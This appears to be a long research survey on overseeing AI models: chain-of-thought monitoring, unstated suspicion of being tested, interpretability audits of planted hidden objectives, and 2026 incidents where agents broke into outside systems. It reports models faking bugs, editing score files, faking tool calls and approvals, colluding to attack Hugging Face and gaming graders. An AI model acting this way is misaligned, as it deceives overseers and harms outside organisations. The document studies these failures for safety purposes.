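AISI had forecast this kind of decline in May 2026. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-profit groups, and concluded that current oversight depends on properties that are likely to erode unless developers intervene. By December, AISI's tests showed many of these properties weakening, and Taylor and colleagues wrote that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

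According to AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the experts in the May report disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their activations will replace models that reason in text. If they do, monitors will have no chain of thought to read. The experts also disagreed about whether watching actions, and blocking or undoing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. The later results don't settle this second question. OpenAI's monitors could recognise highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning, but AISI's action-only monitor missed many of the simpler escapes.

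Pessimism about chain-of-thought monitoring rests mainly on the pressures that could weaken it. Pachocki and colleagues found that silent reasoning improves along with text prediction, and developers are unlikely to give up better text prediction. Commercial pressure may also favor shorter chains of thought, which cost less to produce. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that process supervision, which rewards a model for good intermediate steps, might make models safer but may require training the chain of thought itself. The brief says this could be worth doing even if it makes the text less reliable as evidence.

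There are also grounds for thinking that the decline can be slowed. Long tasks still need written reasoning, and Astra is much easier to monitor when it reasons at length. Monitorability may also respond to training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. In terms of entropy, the reward is for a large value of

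$$I(C; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

where $C$ is the chain of thought and $Y$ is the output. If two outputs are equally likely beforehand and the reasoning makes it certain which one will follow, the value is one bit. If the reasoning is about sunlight on a desk, it is close to zero. The method uses no monitor and no labels, so the model doesn't practise getting past a particular monitor.

It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on synthetic documents. These results don't establish whether it would work on a model like Astra, since much of the problem with Astra is that it can do without written reasoning. AISI also recorded disagreement about whether training of this kind carries over to real deployment.

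OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises. It has not yet said where the limit is. It monitors all tool use by Astra, a policy it adopted internally after the July break-in at Hugging Face. But in October 2026 the outside evaluator METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Around the time of Astra's release, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, The Stack reported. About a day later, OpenAI announced that paying subscribers would get the model within days.

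Outsiders could more easily judge the trend if companies published the relevant facts about all their models, including the ones they never release. Redwood Research, a safety research group, proposes that third parties verify reports of opaque serial depth across each company's near-frontier models, including internal prototypes. Evaluators could do this without seeing the architectures, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Verified depth reports would give early warning of a move to reasoning in activations. They would not have caught Astra's gain in silent arithmetic if little of it came from added depth, so companies would also need to report direct tests of silent reasoning.

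## Unspoken suspicion of being tested, as read by three tools

A model can start to suspect that it is being tested within one forward pass and never write this down, which makes the suspicion a useful case for comparing written reasoning, the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Researchers call it "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model states it.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters because a safety test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. A model that declines to blackmail someone because the situation looks staged might not decline in a real company. Nanda recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to show no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations, because it had become much better at recognising them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation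 Awareness in Language Models* that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

### What the model writes

In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the model is an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports results from six versions of this prompt, each run 30 times on Sonnet 4.5. In 71 percent of the runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. It attempted blackmail in none of them.

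An explicit statement is good evidence that the model suspects a test, but silence is hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When AISI asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 percent of the evaluations and Opus 4.5 only 12.5 percent. Yet Opus 4.6 had mentioned being in an evaluation 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5, so the transcripts alone would have made the newer model look less suspicious.

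Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out two problems with asking a model afterwards whether it suspected a test. The question lets the model combine cues that it had not put together during the task, and a deceptive model might not answer honestly. Activations recorded during the task avoid the first problem and may avoid the second.

### Removing the suspicion from the activations

On the blackmail prompt, the lens showed relevant words before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. Its word lists included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, "leverage", "scandal" and "black" (for "blackmail") at the passage about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement.

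To find out whether the suspicion affected the model's behaviour, the researchers chose 28 tokens that had ranked highly in these lists and clearly concerned artificiality, such as "fake", "simulation" and "mock". They removed the matching lens vectors from the activations at every position in the middle band of layers, then ran the six prompts again:

| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
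| Runs in which the model stated its suspicion | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In the other 167 ablated runs, the model still did not attempt blackmail, and it generally reasoned that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. So suspicion is not the only thing that keeps Sonnet 4.5 from blackmail.

In his review of the study, Nanda raised a more mundane explanation. Since lens vectors are the directions that make the model write particular words, the ablation may have done little more than stop it from writing "fake" or "scenario". Deleting those words from the output vocabulary might also have sharply reduced the stated suspicion. Once a model has written that it is being tested, it has that sentence in its input on every later pass, and may behave better because of it.

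This objection is hard to answer for the fall from 71 to 3 percent, because the fall is close to what the definition of a lens vector predicts. The objection is weaker against the blackmail result. Without the ablation, Sonnet 4.5 left any suspicion unstated in about 52 runs and attempted blackmail in none of them. Nanda takes this as a sign that part of the effect is real. If leaving suspicion unstated were enough to produce blackmail at the rate in the ablated runs, we would expect about four attempts among those 52, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 percent. But those runs are not a random sample, and they may have come mostly from versions of the prompt on which the model would have declined anyway.

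Evidence from other models is mixed. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, more often in contexts that look like evaluations. They then resampled the main model's reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. Type hints were still 7 percentage points more common in the evaluation contexts, and 65 points more common in a smaller replication, so the habit did not depend on the reasoning mentioning a test. By contrast, Donnelly and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding or removing statements about a test changed how often models took covert actions. They also cite a study of open models that found at most small effects.

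The objection applies less to interventions that don't start from output words. The lens researchers found a sparse autoencoder feature that was most active on technical prose, but the lens translated its direction into "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Suppressing this feature cut stated suspicion on the blackmail prompt from 28 of 50 runs to 10 of 50. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment from Sonnet 4.5's system card, in which suppressing features for fake or suspicious content also increased misaligned behaviour.

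A simple control would be to block the 28 tokens during sampling without changing the activations. If blackmail stayed at zero, the ablation must do more than suppress words. Without that control, the result is good evidence that these directions affect whether Sonnet 4.5 attempts blackmail, but weaker evidence that they do so by representing a belief.

### Suspicion in NLA explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a later model, Opus 4.6. In one blackmail transcript, the model declined and did not mention a test, but an NLA explanation contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

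To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had a language model judge whether the explanation referred to an evaluation. They counted a transcript if at least one of its explanations did. The judge agreed with the researchers' hand grades on 97 percent of 186 explanations.

Anthropic gives the resulting rate as 16 percent on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems. The rate was above 5 percent on ten of the sixteen evaluations, including these two, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. On real Claude.ai conversations, from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, the rate was below 1 percent. It was 4 percent on internal coding sessions, or two of 50, and both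 of those sessions were about designing evaluations.

The percentages depend heavily on the rule that one explanation in 50 is enough. If the explanations were independent, only about 6 in every 1,000 would have to mention a test to produce a rate of 26 percent, and NLAs invent details far more often than that. The low rate on Claude.ai shows that they don't invent tests this often on all kinds of text, but they might on text that resembles a benchmark.

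Recognising a benchmark is also different from believing that a test is under way. One explanation that counted as aware was "Consistent with swebench task format". A model trained on text about SWE-bench could represent that format without inferring anything about its own situation. The objection from Šekrst and Geld applies here too, because a mention of the format may be enough to rebuild the activation whether or not the model suspects a test.

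Since nobody can observe the belief directly, the researchers changed things that should strengthen or weaken it and checked whether the measured rate changed accordingly. In one experiment, they steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt announcing a test and its activations on a matched control prompt. Steering towards the test prompt raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.

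In another experiment, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look like real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had analysed a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise.

The NLA could produce these results by detecting suspicion or by detecting something simpler. Rewriting a prompt changes its wording and presumably what the model believes, so a tool that detected only exam-like text would pass too. Steering adds a "test" direction to the activations, which shows that the NLA can report that direction when it is present, but not that it is present in ordinary runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions, and a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean that the model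 believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time.

The NLA also misses suspicion that the model states openly. In the blackmail scenario, the only evaluation in which Opus 4.6 mentioned a test in more than 5 percent of runs, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model stated it. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, but even the explanations for tokens right next to the statement did not mention a test. A low NLA rate is therefore weak evidence that a model does not suspect a test.

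### What agreement between the tools is worth

*Verbalizable Representations* compares the lens with the NLA by reducing each lens reading to a score, the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe". The NLA had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions at which Opus 4.6 began a turn. The lens score separated those 198 from a sample of 594 unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853. It also rose and fell with steering on the same six evaluations, and the more realistic prompts lowered it on all eleven, with statistically significant drops on eight.

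The tools clearly overlap, but one can't replace the other. If the scores formed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the 198 flagged positions would also catch about 6,500 unflagged ones.

The more often the tools make the same mistakes, the less their agreement should raise our confidence. Suppose the model is suspicious in a fifth of transcripts, and each tool flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. When one tool flags a transcript, there is a 67 percent chance that the model is suspicious. A flag from a second tool raises that chance to 94 percent if the two tools' errors are independent, but leaves it at 67 percent if they always make the same errors.

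The lens and the NLA are probably far from independent. Both read the same model's activations, and Nanda expects their readings to correlate because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space. If an activation strongly represents an exam format, both tools may turn it into words about a test. Repeating the NLA's validation experiments with the lens does not rule this out, because the same change to a prompt would change both readings.

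Written reasoning can fail for different reasons, so it is a better cross-check, but it is missing in exactly the cases of interest. It may also match activations poorly from one prompt to the next. Heidari and colleagues built a probe from pairs of sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In each of six open models, the probe separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet its correlation with how clearly the model mentioned a test never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction did as well. (At least 93.9 percent of responses contained no sign of awareness, so there was little to correlate with.)

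Steering along the probe's direction still made the models mention tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. A direction can thus influence what a model writes about being tested even if readings along it poorly predict when the model will mention tests. This is a reason not to treat the blackmail ablation as proof that the lens measures suspicion accurately.

### A model that marks its own suspicion

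Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply the missing ground truth. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. After further training, the model rarely mentioned tests in its reasoning but still used the symbol. On one set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5 percent of answers, and in 94 percent when the researchers told the model it was in an evaluation. When they told the model it was not in an evaluation, the rate was below 1 percent on every set they tried.

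They then tried to predict the symbol from activations that came before it. The best of 22 lens scores had a median AUROC of 0.717 across four sets of prompts. The best of ten probes reached 0.661, and the best reading from an activation oracle reached 0.632. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best versions after seeing the results. On one of the four sets, all three methods were close to chance. The researchers did not test an NLA.

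The symbol mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like a test question. It appeared in nearly all answers to a multiple-choice knowledge exam but in only 0.2 percent of runs in a set of misalignment scenarios for agents, and telling the model it was in an evaluation barely changed that rate. The tools' poor scores show that a tool can pass plausible checks on average and still be unreliable on individual prompts. They don't show that the tools would fail on a staged blackmail plot, since the symbol is so rare in scenarios of that kind.

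The effect of suspecting a test may also depend on what the model thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted Qwen3-32B's statements about being in a test by what the model thought the user was testing. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it thought the test was of its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the test was of its boundaries. A single score for "this is a test" combines both kinds of suspicion, so an evaluator who suppresses all such suspicion may remove a reason to comply along with a reason to refuse.

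## Searching for a hidden objective in a deliberately misaligned model

Researchers had no known answer against which to check most of the readings in the previous section. They can create one by training an objective into a model, and then ask auditors who don't know the objective to find it.

### A model that games its grader

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings of answers. The chatbot learns to write whatever scores highly, which may include answers the reward model overrates. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit such mistakes.

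The researchers made up 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned about them from synthetic documents describing a fictitious University of Oxford study. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52.

The researchers held back the other five biases to check whether the model had learned a general objective or only 47 separate habits. The model also exploited biases outside the 47. These behaviours have nothing in common except that the model has learned that reward models score them highly, so the best explanation is that it pursues a high score.

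At first, the model readily admitted its hidden objective, so the researchers trained it not to, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

### The blind auditing game

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three of them had a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one odd behaviour, then had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

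Auditors got many clues from talking to the model. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and gave only a vague explanation about depth of flavour. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the start of its answer as a "hidden scratchpad" about what not to mention, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. But finding the few training documents about the biases was the breakthrough, because a team could then read the full list or ask the model for all the information it could give about them.

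The best team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One feature responded to text about reward-model biases, and the team found the documents through the training passages that activated it.

Anthropic later found a simpler explanation for this apparent discovery of a secret inside the model. A semantic search, which ranks training documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the documents equally well from the same sentence without using the model's activations. It worked because the sentence and the documents both concern AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

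The SAE did better when the starting point was the model's behaviour. Searching with a chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model biases. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and notes that a real problem may not trace back to a small set of documents.

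### "Reward" and "bias" in the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the Jacobian lens to the same model and to a baseline trained without the hidden objective, taking readings at the start of each response. Some prompts were unrelated to the biases ("What is 17 times 23?"), some touched on one of them (a request for a banana bread recipe), and some asked the model about itself.

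"Reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 words in the middle band of layers on all three kinds of prompt, most often on prompts that touched on a bias. Neither word appeared on any prompt in the baseline. The logit lens did not show either word at the same positions in the misaligned model.

The clean baseline makes it unlikely that the two words are noise. But the researchers knew the objective, so they knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't know it would have seen the two words among more frequent ones such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and might well have overlooked them. Comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint would help the auditor notice them. The words also don't show whether the model exploits biases or tries to avoid them, though questioning it about reward models might help answer that.

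### Automated auditors, with and without the training data

Human teams can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the hidden objective. In July 2025, Anthropic reported on an AI agent that played it repeatedly using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent solved the game in 13 percent of runs. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Pooling findings from many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so these rates may not hold for other models.

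Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the game harder by withholding the training data, which the team that failed had also lacked. They trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and an SAE on generic text that didn't include the Oxford documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game. The auditor won if its report established that the target model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon.

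According to Anthropic, auditors won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical winning run, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the NLA's explanations across the response. Some explanations, mostly at the token that opens the assistant's turn, described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

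The NLA's explanations can mention reward models even though the NLA was not trained on the documents, because its verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, which was trained on them. The verbalizer might therefore add the idea from its own weights, as the reading models did in the experiment on invented people described earlier. This hardly matters for finding the root cause, since any knowledge in the verbalizer's starting weights is also in the audited model. It does matter for the claim that the model was *using* this knowledge when it added the chocolate. There is some evidence that the idea came from the activation. As mentioned earlier, explanations from a later layer often included specific biases but did not include the motive, which would be odd if the verbalizer were drawing only on its own weights.

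The grading may also have favored auditors with an NLA. The researchers found that an earlier rubric gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. They then tuned the grader to match their own judgement of 22 reports. The change is reasonable, but it gives auditors with an NLA another way to earn credit.

When auditors could search the training data, the results depended on which data they had:

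| Data the auditor could search | How it did | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rarely won | Raised the win rate to 12–15% |
| Pretraining data only, which included the Oxford documents | Often found the documents almost immediately | No benefit, and perhaps a distraction |
| Pretraining data and data from later training | Did worse than with pretraining data only | Raised the win rate |

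More data made the auditors worse because they expected the fault to come from later training and mostly searched there. The NLA helped them connect an odd behaviour to its cause, but it didn't help them find significantly more odd behaviours. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition.

With a win rate of 13 percent, at least one of ten independent audits would succeed 75 percent of the time. But someone would still have to pick out the correct report from the wrong ones, so the win rate is less useful than it may sound.

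### A reward hacker at four stages of training

*Verbalizable Representations* also describes a model from MacDiarmid and colleagues that is closer to something a developer might produce by accident. They trained it on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat on a large share of the tasks and became misaligned in broader ways that they had not directly trained. Later safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent.

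The lens researchers gave four checkpoints 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half for code that passes a given test. They forced each response to begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared among the lens's top ten words in the middle layers at that token.

| Checkpoint | Deception words at "I" |
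|---|---|
| Baseline, without the documents or reinforcement learning | Essentially none |
| After the documents | Already substantial |
| After reinforcement learning on coding | Higher |
| After safety training | Lower, but still present |

One prompt asked for a credit card number validator. The baseline's list contained "code", "request" and "prompt". The lists from the other three checkpoints were mostly about deception, which nothing in the request would explain.

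The study interprets these words as a representation of deceptive intent. This is less certain given the second row of the table, where the words appeared before the model had practised any cheating in reinforcement learning. Reading about coding and cheating together may have been enough to link the two, much as Goodfire's reward-hacking direction responded to text that only described cheating. The later rise and fall, however, are what we would expect from a learned disposition. A stronger test would be to remove these directions, as the researchers did with suspicion on the blackmail prompt, and check whether the model cheats less.

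On prompts that didn't involve coding, the lens showed no signal in any checkpoint. An auditor who tested the final model only in conversation would have seen good behaviour and no signal from the lens. With the reward-model objective, however, words that revealed the objective appeared even on a multiplication problem. The absence of a signal is informative only if the auditor has tested the model on the kind of task where it misbehaves.

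### Deception in Opus 4.6, without an answer key

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release found several deceptive episodes that nobody had planted. In an internal coding session, the model had to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system, and failed. It decided to insert a bug and present it as one it had found. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. "Fake" then stayed in the readout while the model wavered between inserting the bug and trying again to find a real one.

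In another episode, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false figures. It showed "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided on the edit, which the researchers think likely reflects an intention to make the figures plausible. In a third episode, the model had a subagent approve its action and passed this off as a human's approval, while the lens showed "fake" and "fraud".

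The transcripts show what the model did. The lens might also show whether the model represented its action as deceptive or simply made a mistake. To judge this, an auditor would need to know how often "fake" appears in honest sessions, for example when a user has asked for made-up test data, because words that suggest deception can appear without any. In the episode with the rigged arithmetic tool, the lens showed "hiding" as the model called the tool, before the wrong result had come back and there was anything to hide. The researchers attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

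An experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 gives some evidence that words in the lens can affect this kind of honesty. The researchers put the model into 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a bug, and asked it for a progress report. On a scale from 0 (admits the fabrication) to 1 (presents the bug as real), it averaged 0.25. Training it to write ethical reflections when interrupted with a question lowered the average to 0.07, even though nobody asked for a reflection in the test. Removing 176 lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22. However, training had strengthened those words, so the result doesn't establish what "fake" was doing in Opus 4.6.

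NLAs revealed a similar case in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value true. The NLA's explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, though the model never wrote that it intended to do so. Most readers would find the variable suspicious, but its purpose is open to interpretation, and no training record can establish it.

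When researchers don't know the correct answers, they may end up scoring one tool against another. In one test, an automated auditor judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts, and its answers were scored against the findings of the NLA study. On four transcripts, the auditor did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with the NLA. On the transcript where the model switched to Russian, it scored 6.0 out of 10 with the lens and 9.9 with the NLA, because the lens showed nothing Russian before the word "vodka". The scoring counts this as a miss by the lens, but it could also be an error by the NLA. The earlier test that replaced "vodka" with "champagne" favours the NLA. However, the auditor saw the lens's output at only one layer, so Russian content may have been readable at another.

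### Planted objectives and ones that arise by themselves

Both of the misaligned models on which the lens succeeded were trained on documents about their misbehaviour. Those documents gave the models words for their objectives, and the lens depends on such words. An objective that develops during reinforcement learning might have no short name and no description anywhere in the training data, and a well-practised habit might bypass the J-space altogether.

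In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects an auditor's success. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. They taught the behaviour through either documents or example conversations, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An automated auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses. Averaged over tools, it succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, and 22.2 percent of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger one.

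White-box tools followed the same pattern. On the easiest models, they raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. The best tool overall needed no access to activations. It used another model to write many text openings, which the target continued outside the usual chat format, and it raised the success rate from 35.5 to 58.0 percent. (The benchmark came out before the NLA and the Jacobian lens, so it tested neither.)

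Some of the white-box tools' weakness came from how the auditor used them. On a model that wrote code to fit specific tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have followed up on those features.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, into small models of about one billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Even so, how well the Jacobian lens and three other tools could detect a habit varied widely between these models. A habit was often harder to detect when it was worked into the model's original preference training, which was the most realistic method,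 or when a fresh model was trained on the outputs of one that already had the habit.

These results suggest that planted behaviours are unrealistically easy to find, but crude training can also make them harder to find by damaging the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models from the same collection and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept their general abilities through the training. Its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. The two findings are compatible because ease of detection can depend both on how the behaviour enters the training data and on how much the training damages the model.

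Success rates on planted objectives are therefore most useful for comparing tools on the same model. They don't give even a rough estimate of how often an audit would find an objective that arose by itself. The evidence that audits work is better for models that don't try to hide their objectives. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on models trained to sabotage the company openly. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the two harmless ones.

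A clean audit is much less reassuring when the objective is concealed. Suppose we think a model has a concealed objective with 10 percent probability, and an audit would find it 13 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls only to 8.8 percent. With a detection rate of 42 percent, it falls to 6.1 percent.

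## Reconstructing the 2026 security incidents from transcripts and activations

An auditor searches a model for bad behaviour, whereas investigators of a security incident already know what the model did and need to explain it. In the summer of 2026, investigators had several incidents to explain after agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. METR, an outside evaluator, investigated OpenAI's agents almost entirely from text, while Anthropic could also rerun its own models and read their activations.

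### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a specified software weakness. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

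The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks with no valid solution and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected the research to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

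METR checked the messages and transcripts against each other by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the action that had sent each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant message traffic, and that it had transcripts of a little over 90 percent of the activity itself.

METR could learn so much from the text because the agents wrote so freely. At least a fifth of them were interested in doctoring the record of their actions, which they expected the scorer to read, but they didn't seem interested in disguising their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's policy of avoiding training on chains of thought may have left the models unconcerned about who reads them.

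OpenAI has said that the reasoning monitor it uses in deployment was not running on these tests and would have caught the activity more than a day earlier. This is plausible because the agents were so open about what they were doing. But it is OpenAI's own estimate, and METR's agreed scope did not include the effectiveness of safeguards.

### What METR could not rule out

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, agents faked tool calls so that the transcript shows a different command from the one the computer ran. The true share is probably higher, because METR's search missed several cases that it found by other means. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler tampering. Agents had also gained wider access to the system that stored the messages by the time OpenAI copied them on July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages,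 but could not rule it out.

Another weakness was that METR left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. These agents used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident also ran on Sol. The analysis agents made mistakes that METR took some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR did not notice them lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

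The other 95 percent or so of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could query it. METR could read the reasons an agent gave for joining the attack, but it couldn't remove one message from the agent's context and test whether the agent would still have joined.

### Anthropic's revised explanation

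In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic looked for further cases by scanning about 481 million transcripts and having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no others of similar severity.

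In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that the internet they were using was simulated, and Anthropic assumed they believed it. In September, it revised that account and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models wrote.

This lesson applies less to the Hugging Face transcripts, because an agent that writes that an attack is out of scope and then joins it has not excused its actions. The claim "This is only a simulation" needs more checking because it excuses whatever the agent does next.

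Anthropic's researchers read the models' reasoning, paused transcripts to ask the models questions, and edited transcripts to see how the models would continue. They also read activations from two of the models. The main conclusions rest on the following evidence:

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Internal readings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 explained away signs that the internet was real | Its reasoning, compared with the judgement of copies that saw each piece of evidence alone | Weak signs of unstated doubt |
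| Such signs would not have stopped it unless they were unambiguous | Replays with edited evidence | None |
| An unreleased research model judged evidence in favour of continuing | Its reasoning, and its answers when questioned | Weak signs of rationalising |
| The research model might easily not have stopped when it did | Replays from that point | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was real but assumed it had permission | Its reasoning, its answers and replays | None |

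In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its reasoning, it clearly treated the results of its actions as signs that it was on the real internet only three times, about 1 percent of the time. When separate copies of the model saw the same results one at a time, they judged 79 percent to come from real systems. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but the context of the session biased its interpretation.

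The researchers used replays to test whether recognising the evidence that the network was real would have changed what Mythos 5 did. They added signs that the network was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. The model stopped uploading by the original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do it in 22 percent of replays.

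Part of the reason seems to be that the model tends to continue what it was already doing. A reminder of the task's scope stopped the model in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in 40 percent when three of the model's own turns came after the reminder.

The most reassuring part of the research model's transcript, where it recognised a real company's name and stopped attacking, was not typical of its behaviour. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. For Opus 4.7, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the target from about 69 to 23 percent.

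### What the internal readings added

Anthropic analyzed the Mythos 5 transcript with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and the template lens, which compares an activation with the average activation before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the lens gave raised scores to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions, compared with 8.2 percent in matched controls, although the text contained no hedging. The NLA's explanations described something as real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated.

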